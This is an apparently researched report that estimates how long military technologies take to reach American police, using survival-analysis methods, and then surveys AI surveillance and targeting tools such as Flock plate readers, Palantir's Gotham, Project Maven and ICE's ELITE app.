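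Several rules restrict arming police drones. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the FAA authorizes it, and in 2026 the surplus program still excluded armed drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but its legislature had dropped the bill's ban on less-lethal weapons, so state law still allowed police to use a drone with a Taser or tear gas.

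In June 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop a drone with a Taser for use in schools. Nine members of the company's ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project within days. Hall's theory predicts that this kind of crisis will make people accept new controls, but the public reaction to the drone was negative.

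Police in other countries have gone further. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers. Haiti's government began attacking gangs with explosive drones in March 2025, in operations that involved police and foreign contractors. Gangs controlled most of the capital by then, so the fighting was closer to war than to ordinary police work. If it counts as policing, the first-use lag for lethal drones is about 24 years.

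American police have generally not used armed robots, with one well-known exception. On July 7, 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set it off. He was the first person American police are known to have killed with a robot.

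The Dallas police had improvised, as soldiers in Iraq had when they attached mines to small scouting robots. The soldiers did this sometime between the 2003 invasion and 2009, when the writer P. W. Singer described it, so the lag is between seven and 13 years. The robot was ordinary police equipment. Hall cites more than 1,000 surplus transfers of robotic items between 2001 and mid-2020, and a department that owns any such robot could do what Dallas did in a few hours, so lack of equipment does not explain why other departments have not done the same.

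The more likely explanations are that such situations are rare and that departments know how people would react. A 2021 California law requires police to get local elected officials' approval for military equipment, and San Francisco's police included robots in the policy they submitted. In November 2022 the city's supervisors voted eight to three to let officers use robots to kill in extreme cases. They reversed the decision a week later after protests.

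San Francisco's officials had to vote in public on a weapon that people could easily picture, whereas departments with cell-site simulators had signed agreements not to discuss them. This difference probably explains much of why police surveillance tools have met less resistance than remote weapons, even though the surveillance tools affect far more people.

The table gives these cases in the same form as the others. The entries for drones and robots cover lethal use only.

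| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-site simulators | Not public | By 1995 for the FBI; probably by 2003 for local police | Unknown, possibly negative | Not established | Not established |
| Through-the-wall radar | About 2006 | By 2012, US Marshals | About 6 years | Not established | Not established |
| Heat beam | Sent to Afghanistan in 2010 but not used | None known | No start date | Not yet | No start date |
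| Armed drones | 2001 | None known in the United States by the end of 2025; 2025 in Haiti, if it counts | More than 24 years in the United States; about 24 in Haiti | Not yet | More than 24 years |
| Robots carrying explosives | Between 2003 and 2009 | 2016 | 7 to 13 years | Not yet | More than 16 years |

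## From the cases to a base rate

The lags measured so far mix countries, agencies and definitions, so they need common rules before they can form a base rate. The table has one row for each technology that soldiers used in the field before American police did. The police date is American where one is known, and federal agencies count as police. Where the evidence shows only that police were using a technology by a certain year, the lag runs to that year, so many of the figures are upper limits. A number in parentheses is the shortest lag the evidence could support, for example if test flights count as police use.

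| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag, years | Spread lag, years | Channel | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas | 1914 | By 1922 | 8 (4) | About 9 | Former soldiers | Medium |
| Helicopters | 1944 | By 1948 | 4 | At most 53 | Commercial sale | High |
| M16-type rifles | Mid-1960s | By 2009 | 44 (a few) | Not established | Surplus | Low |
| Image intensifiers | 1966 | By 1972 | 6 | At most 34 | Commercial sale | Medium |
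| Thermal imaging | By 1966 | About 1976 | 10 | At most 34 | Commercial sale | Medium |
| Rubber and plastic bullets | 1970 | By 1981, Northern Ireland | 11 (8) | At most 43 | Unclear | Medium |
| Flash-bang grenades | By 1977 | Mid-1980s | 8 (0) | At most 20 | Contact between elite units | Medium |
| Small drones | 1991 | By 2009 | 18 (14) | At most 34 | Commercial sale | Low |
| Large surveillance drones | 1995 | 2005, border agency | 10 | More than 31 | Commercial sale | High |
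| Armed drones | 2001 | None known | More than 24 | More than 24 | None | High |
| Acoustic hailing devices | About 2003 | By 2009 | 6 (1) | Not established | Commercial sale | Medium |
| Robots carrying explosives | 2003 to 2009 | 2016 | 13 (7) | More than 16 | Police improvisation | Medium |
| Through-the-wall radar | About 2006 | By 2012, US Marshals | 6 | Not established | Commercial sale | Medium |
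| Mine-resistant vehicles | 2007 | By 2013 | 6 | More than 19 | Surplus | High |
| Wide-area aerial cameras | 2007 | By 2016 | 9 (5) | More than 19 | Former officers | Medium |

High confidence means that other plausible dates for the same device would change the first-use lag by no more than about two years, and low confidence means they could change it by ten or more.

The table leaves out several technologies from earlier sections. Police had stun weapons, facial recognition and Kevlar vests before soldiers did. The date the military first used cell-site simulators is not public, and the military never used its heat beam in the field. Handheld face matching is a form of facial recognition, so it has no row of its own.

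That leaves 14 completed cases and one censored case, armed drones.

### The typical lag

The median first-use lag of the completed cases is 8.5 years, and the range is 4 to 44. Ten of the 14 took ten years or less. Leaving out the rifles lowers the mean from 11.4 years to about 9, but the median only from 8.5 to 8. Times to an event often include a few very long values like the rifles', which is why medical researchers seldom use the mean, according to *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003).

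| Channel | Cases | First-use lags | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial sale | 7 | 4, 6, 6, 6, 10, 10, 18 | 6 |
| Former soldiers or contact between units | 3 | 8, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Surplus transfer | 2 | 6, 44 | 25 |
| Improvised or unclear | 2 | 11, 13 | 12 |

Commercial sale is the only channel with more than three cases. The surplus median of 25 years is the midpoint of two very different cases, so it isn't typical of either. The cases don't show whether commercial sales are faster than transfers through former soldiers and elite units. Sales look faster, but using the shortest defensible dates reverses the order, to 6 years for sales and 4 for former soldiers and elite units. No technology in the table first reached police through a federal grant or shared research, although both channels helped some technologies spread.

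### Counting the case that is still waiting

A median of completed cases leaves out armed drones, which have not reached domestic police after 24 years, already longer than 13 of the other 14 technologies took. But recording their lag as 24 years would wrongly treat them as having arrived.

Doctors have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the patient is known to be alive. Here "alive" means that police have not yet used the technology. The calculation goes through the lags in order:

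1. Count the cases still waiting just before that lag.
2. Divide the number that arrive at that lag by the number waiting, and subtract the result from one. This gives the share that keeps waiting.
3. Multiply that share by the shares from all the earlier lags.

The share still waiting after t years is S(t) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × …, with one factor for each lag up to t. Here r is the number waiting and d is the number arriving. A censored case stays in r until the last year for which its status is known and then drops out. In *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay*, the next r equals the old r minus the arrivals and the cases censored in between.

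| Lag, years | Waiting just before | Arrivals | Share that keeps waiting | Share still waiting overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 93% |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 10/14 | 67% |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 53% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 47% |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 33% |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 27% |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 20% |
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 13% |
| 44 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

The median is nine years, the first lag at which the overall share falls to half or less. Including armed drones therefore raises the median by only half a year. Counting the heat beam's 2010 deployment to Afghanistan as field use would add a second censored case, at 16 years, but the median would still be nine.

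The last row of the table is misleading. Armed drones drop out after 24 years, leaving only the rifles, so the share of technologies yet to reach police falls to zero when the rifles arrive. Taken literally, this means every military technology reaches the police within 44 years. The method assumes that a censored case has the same prospects as the cases still under observation, an assumption Clark and colleagues call uninformative censoring. That is hard to believe here, because federal law, public opposition and the surplus program's rules all make an armed police drone less likely, and none of them stopped police from getting rifles.

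Clark and colleagues suggest that ending such a curve early may be sensible because few cases remain in the tail. Stopping at 18 years is reasonable here, when 13% of the technologies had not yet reached domestic police.

The "by" dates are another problem for the method, because they give only the latest year a technology could have arrived. Clark and colleagues call this left censoring. Counting such cases as if they arrived in that year makes the curve fall too late, so nine years is probably too long for the devices as defined in the table.

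### How long spread takes

Seven technologies have spread, with lags of 9, 20, 34, 34, 34, 43 and 53 years and a median of 34. Another five have not spread, and three have no usable evidence either way. The Kaplan–Meier calculation covers the seven that have spread and the five that have not, and shows how those five censored cases affect the result.

| Lag, years | Waiting just before | Arrivals | Share that keeps waiting | Share still waiting overall |
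|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 92% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 80% |
| 34 | 5 | 3 | 2/5 | 32% |
| 43 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16% |
| 53 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

Between the first two rows, the number waiting falls from 11 to 8 because three cases are censored at 16, 19 and 19 years. An estimated 80% of technologies have not spread after 20 years. Among the completed cases alone, the share is five in seven, or 71%. The median is 34 years with or without the censored cases.

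That median depends heavily on when someone measured adoption. Both night-vision lags are 34 years because the Bureau of Justice Statistics reported on the devices in 2000, but at least one of them may have passed the threshold much earlier. The nine-year lag for tear gas may instead be too short, because it comes from an estimate for 1923 and not from a survey. A strict rule that accepted only surveys would have to use the Bureau's modern ones, which found that 72% of local officers worked for departments that authorized chemical agents in 1990, and 89% in 1993. Counting to 1990 would give tear gas a spread lag of 76 years, though by 2000 the most commonly authorized agents were products like pepper spray.

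Technologies can also fall back below the threshold. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, departments that authorized stun weapons employed 27% of local officers in 1997 and 24% in 2000. The share for flash-bangs fell from 55% to 44%. As with image intensifiers, a few large departments could account for much of these declines.

So 34 years is a loose upper bound on the median, which may be much lower. The evidence is stronger that technologies take longer to spread among police than to reach first use, because four that police had used by 2016 still don't appear to have spread.

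### A range for the next technology

A forecaster also needs to know how far the next case might fall from the median. One simple rule does not assume that the lags follow any particular distribution. If the next technology is comparable to the 14 completed ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 15 places in a ranking from shortest lag to longest. The chance that its lag exceeds the longest so far is therefore 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of completed cases. Here that is 1 in 15, or about 7%.

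By the same reasoning, the new case has a 13 in 15 chance (87%) of falling between the shortest and longest lags, 4 and 44 years. That range is too wide to be much use. Dropping the shortest and longest lags narrows it to 6 to 18 years and lowers the chance to 11 in 15 (73%). These percentages are approximate because several lags are tied at 6, 8 and 10 years. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each value.

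Cases are "comparable" here if they are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their labels (the technologies' names and dates) would not change the probabilities. The rule holds only if the next technology is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so it fails if a forecaster has a reason to expect a longer or shorter lag this time, such as a new law or a much lower price.

*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that, even when the cases are exchangeable, a probability like the 7% is an average over repeated draws of all the cases together, not the chance given the particular ones already seen. A different set of 14 technologies might have had a longest lag of 15 years or 70, and the chance of the next technology exceeding it could have been well above or below 7%.

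Censoring weakens the rule further, because the 14 completed cases are the ones that arrived soon enough for someone to record them and so are not a fair sample of all the cards. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that censored and completed cases carry different amounts of information, which breaks exchangeability. Statisticians can correct for this by giving extra weight to completed cases that had a high chance of being censored, an approach that *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) adapts. But estimating that chance requires more than the one censored case available here.

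Including armed drones would partly fix this for short periods. We don't know when they will reach police, but we know that their lag is longer than 18 years. The next technology would then be the sixteenth.

| Next technology's lag | Completed cases only | With armed drones included |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 years | 13% | 13% |
| 6 to 18 years | 73% | 69% |
| Over 18 years, or never | 13% | 19% |

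The right-hand column is the better forecast because it includes the clearest case of a technology that has not reached domestic police. It has no upper limit, since nobody knows how long the longest case will take.

### How much the choices matter

Choosing different cases or dates changes the median, but by less than one might expect given the uncertainty about individual cases. The figures here use only completed cases.

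| Choice | Completed cases | Median first-use lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 14 | 8.5 |
| Shortest defensible dates | 14 | 6 |
| Broader definitions of night vision and drones | 14 | 9.5 |
| Without rifles and small drones | 12 | 8 |
| One value for each war or conflict | 8 | 9 |
| Earliest known police use in any country | 14 | 7.5 |
| Police-first technologies added | 17 | 8 |

The largest differences arise because the broader definitions count night vision from the sniper scopes of the Second World War, and both kinds of drone from the reconnaissance drones of the Vietnam War. These earlier starting dates add decades to three lags, but the size of extreme values has very little effect on a median.

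Definitions matter far more for a single technology. Mine-resistant trucks took at most six years to reach police, but if all armored vehicles counted as one technology, the lag would start with the armored cars of the First World War. Lenco, which makes the BearCat, built its first tactical vehicle for law enforcement in 1999, according to Police Magazine, so the lag would be about 85 years unless an earlier police vehicle counts.

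Rifles and small drones are the two most disputed cases. Police may have bought the M16's civilian version within a few years, and most of their drones came from consumer companies. Without these two cases, the completed lags run from 4 to 13 years, and the Kaplan–Meier median, which includes armed drones, falls from nine years to eight. The rule for the next case would give a 1 in 13 chance of a lag longer than 13 years. That is almost the same probability as before, but the longest lag has fallen from 44 years to 13, so the forecast looks more precise only because it omits two cases.

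The list's bias toward well-known technologies is a more serious problem than any of its dates. Most of these technologies came to notice because a reporter, a court or a historian wrote about their arrival, and hardly anyone writes about equipment that police never bought. The list may therefore be missing some technologies that have already gone more than 18 years without reaching police.

| Missing non-arrivals | Kaplan–Meier median, years |
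|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 12 or more | More than 18 |

Police lack many military weapons, including torpedoes and heavy artillery, and whether these belong in the reference class is a matter of judgment. Police have no use for a torpedo, so its absence isn't evidence about a technology they would want. If the class includes only tools with an obvious police use, few cases are probably missing and the median is fairly reliable. But it is easier to judge what was obvious in hindsight, and a forecaster who defines the class by what police ended up wanting has nearly assumed the answer.

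Fame also hides some quick transfers, such as surplus computers that have dropped off the inventories. Such cases would probably shorten the median.

The cases aren't independent either. Five of the 14 completed ones come from the years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when military spending, homeland security grants and returning veterans all affected police at once. Dependence does not necessarily invalidate the rule for the next case. Kuchibhotla gives the example of values that each add a separate random amount to one shared amount, which makes them dependent but still exchangeable. This example would describe the technologies reasonably well if they all came from the same war. But they come from several wars, and the next one may come from another, in which case it would not share the circumstances that made the Iraq-era lags similar.

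Taking one median for each conflict leaves eight values, from 4 to 18 years. The chance that the next case exceeds the longest then rises to 1 in 9, or 11%. Eight is probably closer to the real amount of evidence than 14.

The American focus could bias the result in either direction. A first-use lag ends as soon as one agency buys the technology, and the United States, with thousands of agencies, is more likely to have an unusually eager buyer than a country with a few dozen police forces. But French police used tear gas before American police did, and West German police used flash-bangs first. Records from other countries are thinner, and further research there could only shorten the lag to first use anywhere in the world.

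Agencies also differ predictably in whether and when they adopt technology. *The Adoption of Robotics by Government Agencies* (Whitford, Yates and colleagues, 2019) used two censuses of American crime laboratories and found that a laboratory's budget, the demands on it and its level of professionalism all predicted whether it adopted robots. Large police departments also tend to buy earlier than small ones. First-use lags therefore describe unusual departments, such as New York's and Chicago's, and are a poor guide to when an ordinary department will buy.

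### Whether lags have shortened

If lags have become shorter over the century, the older cases are a poor guide to the next one. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes they have not. Clark and colleagues warn that patients who join a study late may get better treatment than those who joined early, and that combining the two groups can give spurious results.

The seven completed cases in which military field use began between 1914 and 1977 have a median lag of eight years, and the seven that began between 1991 and 2007 have a median of nine. But the five newest, from the years of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, have a median of six, which looks like a recent acceleration.

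Part of that acceleration exists because recent technologies have had less time to reach police, so those that have already reached them nearly always did so quickly. A technology that soldiers first used in 2007 can have a completed lag of at most 19 years today. If its real lag is 40 years, it won't count as completed until 2047.

A fairer test is how many technologies arrived within ten years, because every case in the table has had at least that long. Five of the seven that began by 1977 did. Of the eight later ones, which include armed drones, five did. These figures show no sign that the delay is shortening, but with so few cases a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed.

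### How economists measure adoption

Economists have studied adoption lags with far more data. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and electricity, in 166 countries over two centuries. It reports an average lag of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. The final version, published in 2010, puts the average at 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extends the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and reports an average of 41 years.

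These averages are more than four times the police median, but the economists count from a technology's invention, while the police median is based on lags from military field use, which often comes after years of development. For facial recognition in the United States, the lag is 38 years from the first research but zero or negative from military field use.

The end point differs too. Comin and Hobijn estimated when each country adopted a technology from yearly totals, such as the amount of electricity produced, rather than looking up its first railway or telephone. In their model, a newly adopted technology gains a lot from each additional version at first and less later, so the bend in the curve of a country's totals shows roughly when adoption began. This works for telephones, which governments counted every year, but nobody has comparable totals for police flash-bangs.

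The economists did find that lags have shortened. In Fink and colleagues' data, the average lag ranges from 119 years for steam and motor ships, invented in 1788, to two years for 4G mobile networks, introduced in 2009. Their summary gives an average of 15 years for technologies since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with their figures of seven years for 3G and two for 4G. The decline isn't uniform, since solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries narrowed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

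In advanced economies, the lag was about 0.7% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, according to Fink and colleagues. At that rate, a ten-year police lag in 1914 would have shrunk to a little over five years by 2007. The police cases neither confirm nor rule out a decline of that size.

Their data also show that differences between technologies explained about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between adopting countries about 28%. The overall average was a poor prediction of the lag for any particular country and technology, even though it was based on 1,275 such combinations. The police median is based on only 14 cases.

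## AI surveillance and targeting in policing so far

American police already use a great deal of AI surveillance, and most of it reached them without passing through the armed forces. License plate readers began with the police, and police bought video search and self-steering drones at least as early as soldiers did. The main exception is software that combines scattered records into one profile, which intelligence agencies and troops had before police. AI targeting is also in use, most visibly in immigration enforcement, where officers carry an app that maps people they might arrest.

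### License plate networks

A license plate reader photographs every passing car, converts the plate to text and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. *What We Know* (Seets 2026) dates plate readers to Britain in the mid-1970s, where their developers wanted to help terrorism investigations. A reader that only checks a list can alert police to a listed car. If a department stores every reading with its time and place, it can also track cars, because an officer can look up where a car was last week. If departments pool their readings, software can reconstruct a car's movements across a much larger area.

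Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, now leads this market. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Flock's roadside cameras upload a record of each passing car to the country's largest vehicle surveillance database. Thousands of police agencies are customers, and the company encourages them to share data. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* describes agencies that routinely search thousands of networks nationwide, even when they have no reason to think the car has left the area. Some of the searches targeted activist groups.

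Flock's software records a car's make, body style, roof rack and bumper stickers as well as its plate number, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. Police can therefore search for a car without knowing its plate number, and a description from a witness who only glimpsed it may be enough.

Flock and its competitors don't publish the locations of their cameras, so the best public counts come from volunteers. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) cites one map that showed 133,607 plate readers in August 2026, about 110,000 of them Flock's. Volunteers have probably missed some. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025, but it has an incentive to overstate that number.

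Plate readers had spread well before most of these cameras went up. Haskins and Chapman reported that most large agencies had plate readers by 2014, which almost certainly puts the technology past the one-quarter threshold. The larger change since then has been the linking of separate readers into a national search. A survey that records only whether a department owns a reader would miss that change.

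Some cities are leaving Flock's network. Police officers in several places have used Flock to stalk people, Seets notes, and members of Congress have proposed tighter rules and a ban. The Week's *Tools of surveillance* reports that 21 groups, including the Los Angeles police, stopped or began to stop using Flock in July 2026. The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replies that the cameras don't recognize faces and that customers own the images. Flock still has thousands of customers, but the Los Angeles police department is one of the country's largest.

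### Searching video

A detective with 200 hours of security footage used to have to watch it all. Video analysis software now does the first pass. A neural network trained on labeled pictures draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it as a person, a car or a backpack. The software stores the labels with the time and camera, and the detective searches them. Newer models can also convert a written phrase and a picture into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the picture. That lets someone search for "white pickup with a ladder" even if nobody created a label for ladders.

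Police use such tools on much more than street-camera footage. Ynetnews' *Drones, data and detectives* describes a system called Longeye, which police in Redmond, Washington, began using in 2025. Longeye went through 60 hours of prison phone calls in minutes and helped solve an old murder. New Orleans police search their records, images and video with software from the company Peregrine, typing questions as they would into Google. Flock's customers can also search in ordinary language.

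Ynetnews presents these products as battlefield technology brought into domestic use, but also calls them civilian technologies that armies had borrowed. The military connection is often a person's background. American veterans founded ZeroEyes in 2018, for example, but its purpose was to help in mass shootings by detecting guns in camera feeds.

By 2012, New York's police had software that could flag an unattended bag on camera. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known program for analyzing video, reached the field in December 2017. On these dates the police were about five years ahead, though soldiers may have had simpler software earlier. Investors expect the police market to grow. They put more than $2 billion into at least 24 American crime-fighting startups in two years, over five times as much as in the previous two years.

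### Drones that steer themselves

Over 1,000 agencies are now allowed to fly first-responder drones beyond a pilot's sight, and these drones need to avoid trees and wires without much help. The drone's cameras cover every direction, and software compares successive pictures to calculate how the drone has moved and how far away each object is. The software uses this to build a rough three-dimensional map and keeps recalculating a safe path. The operator chooses a destination or a person to follow, and the software steers. *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that such drones can follow one vehicle across an entire city.

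More than 1,000 law enforcement and security agencies use drones made by the American company Skydio, which have also flown in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline*. Skydio's history doesn't fit the "war-to-homeland pipeline" very well. Its first product, in 2018, was a consumer drone that followed and filmed cyclists and hikers. Police in Chula Vista were flying a Skydio drone by 2020, before the US Army chose one as a small reconnaissance drone in 2022. The company has also had serving police officers test its drones and recommend them to other departments, much as Axon did with stun weapons.

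Anduril, now a major weapons company, also found an early customer in law enforcement. Its Lattice software combines readings from cameras, radar and other sensors and alerts a person when something moves. US border agents were testing towers that ran it in 2018. Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology* (2026) reports that the Army signed a contract with Anduril in March 2026 that is worth up to $20 billion and includes Lattice. The company's British manager has promoted the software as a way to speed up an army's "kill chains".

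### Joining records into one profile

A person may appear in an arrest file under one spelling, in a license database under another and in a phone company's records only as a number. Data fusion software imports all three records and uses details such as a birth date or a shared address to determine whether they describe the same person. It then links that person to others who have used the same phone, car or home. A wrong match can attach one person's warrant to another person's address.

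Palantir's software stores records, but analysts can in effect also use it for surveillance. A description of the product in the National Security Archive explains that an analyst can save a search that runs constantly, so new records appear in the results as they arrive.

Palantir, the best-known company in this business, took a fairly clear path from intelligence agencies to police. The CIA's venture capital arm gave it seed money in 2005, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people'*. Palantir released its Gotham platform in 2008, and American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used the company's software to avoid ambushes and roadside bombs, as Built In's *Inside Palantir* describes.

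Police in New Orleans had Palantir's software by 2012. AIM Research's *Palantir Started By Spying on a City Now Sells AI for War* recounts that the company worked through a local nonprofit and the city council never saw a contract. The software mapped people's relationships, gave residents risk scores and helped police draw up lists of targets. The account is secondhand, but it resembles what happened in Baltimore, where a private foundation passed on the money for surveillance flights. Counting from 2008, the first-use lag is at most about four years, as short as any in the base-rate table. It could be shorter, because Los Angeles police were also customers and may have started earlier.

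Responsible Statecraft reports that hundreds of police departments can use Gotham. Many probably access it through shared regional centers, which would explain how small departments can afford it.

Palantir began working with ICE, the immigration agency, in 2014, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. Until 2022 the agency had a Palantir app called Falcon, which showed the locations of agents and targets during operations. ICE's main Palantir product was a case management system for investigators. The agency's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) covers $49.9 million of support and improvements for that system, which grew under later agreements.

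| Date | Agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Five-year order for the case management system | Up to $95.9 million at first, later $159.4 million |
| April 2025 | ImmigrationOS, added to the 2022 order | About $30 million |
| September 2025 | Further support for ImmigrationOS | $29.9 million |
| February 2026 | Purchase agreement for the whole Department of Homeland Security | Up to $1 billion by February 2031 |

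The figures for the 2022 order come from HigherGov, a contract database, and the September 2025 figure comes from OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*. If the two ImmigrationOS awards are separate sums, they account for nearly all of the order's growth.

ImmigrationOS is a targeting tool as well as an upgrade for investigators. ICE's justification for buying it, reproduced in HigherGov's *Investigative Case Management*, lists "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization" among the system's purposes. ICE acquired it by changing an existing contract, without asking other companies to bid. While an armored truck at least requires a new purchase, an agency can add a capability to software it already owns through an amendment that few people will read.

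The 2026 agreement makes further additions easier because agencies across the department can buy Palantir's products without a separate competition each time, as SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B* (2026) explains. The agreement's $1 billion value is a ceiling, and the federal contract record, FPDS (2026), shows that the department committed no money on the day it signed. The record also shows that only one company made an offer. The U.S. Army stresses that the $10 billion value of its own agreement with Palantir, which covers up to ten years, is also a maximum.

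ICE has continued to expand its use of Palantir. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found records of a plan to load LexisNexis data into a Palantir system. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reports that in October 2026 the agency canceled a competition for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir.

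### How armies select targets with software

Military targeting normally has five steps. The armed forces collect data, software or an analyst detects something in it, an analyst nominates it as a target, a commander approves it, and someone carries out the strike. AI has mostly sped up detection and nomination.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software, but after employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir now makes the main product, the Maven Smart System, and Fortune (2025) calls Maven the company's signature AI offering for armed forces.

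Maven puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Image recognition software marks what might be a tank or a rocket launcher, and an analyst checks the mark and can add the object to a list of proposed targets. A commander weighs each target's military value against the likely harm to civilians, often with a lawyer's advice. The system can also suggest which aircraft or gun to use. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that month.

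Bloomberg also reported that one officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. In the same account, human analysts identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has presumably improved, but a reviewer with 45 seconds per target has little time to catch its mistakes.

American officials reply that people check every suggestion and make every decision to use force. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has acknowledged that customers sometimes use its products to kill people. More recently, the US military has used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in bombing Iran, according to The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026).

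Maven mainly looks for objects, whereas a reported Israeli system called Lavender scores people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000. A manual check of a sample had found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

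The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts examine each target independently. The two accounts differ mainly over how much the analysts relied on the program.

### How police and immigration officers select people

Police were scoring people before Lavender became public. New Orleans police were doing so in 2012, and Chicago's police began a list in 2013 that ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim. RAND researchers who studied an early version of the list found that it didn't reduce gun violence, though people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Chicago dropped the list in 2019.

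The best-documented current tool is ICE's ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), made by Palantir. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, it fills a map with people officers might deport, opens a file on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Unlike Chicago's score, this one does not estimate what a person might do. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources.

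An ICE official testified in court that officers using the ELITE map to plan raids avoid a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lives there, and prefer denser places, according to the transcript quoted in *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026). Denser places can yield more arrests even when the records are less reliable. A house with one pin at 90% would offer 0.9 expected arrests, while an apartment building with 20 pins at 50% would offer ten, even though half of those records would be wrong and the building would be full of people who aren't on any list. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites testimony that officers use the tool to find "target rich" areas. According to Skinner, Palantir says ELITE is not meant for choosing locations this way.

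According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, a leaked user guide describes a heat map, lists of targets that officers can export, and "special operations" against groups chosen in advance, for which officers may need to turn off some of the normal safeguards.

In its public AI inventory, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* much more narrowly, as using AI to extract addresses from documents such as warrants. DHS adds that officers review the results and that the output is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on anyone. Both descriptions can be partly true, because the language model may only extract addresses while the rest of the app maps and ranks them. But the public can learn very little about how ICE picks a neighborhood from an inventory entry that covers only the language model.

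The description also determines which safeguards apply. The government presumes that AI for law enforcement is "high-impact", a category that requires extra testing and monitoring, but an agency can decide that a particular tool doesn't qualify. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact and 46 more, including ELITE, that DHS had exempted in this way.

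The date of first use is slightly uncertain. DHS lists the ELITE app as operational from June 7, 2025, but Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that it appeared on deportation officers' phones during the Minneapolis surge that winter. A limited release followed by a wider one would fit both dates. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is now standard on those phones, and new officers could open it before their background checks were complete.

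ICE also uses a language model to summarize tips from the public and pick out urgent ones, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. This affects whom the agency investigates, even though the model doesn't select targets.

The military and immigration systems line up closely until the last step.

| Step | Maven | ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drone video, satellite images, other intelligence | Government records and other personal data |
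| Detect or score | Marks possible military objects | Extracts addresses and scores their reliability |
| Nominate | Analyst adds an object to a target list | Officer selects a person or an area from a map or list |
| Approve | Commander, often with legal advice | Officers review leads; public details are scarce |
| Act | Strike | Visit, stop, arrest or raid |

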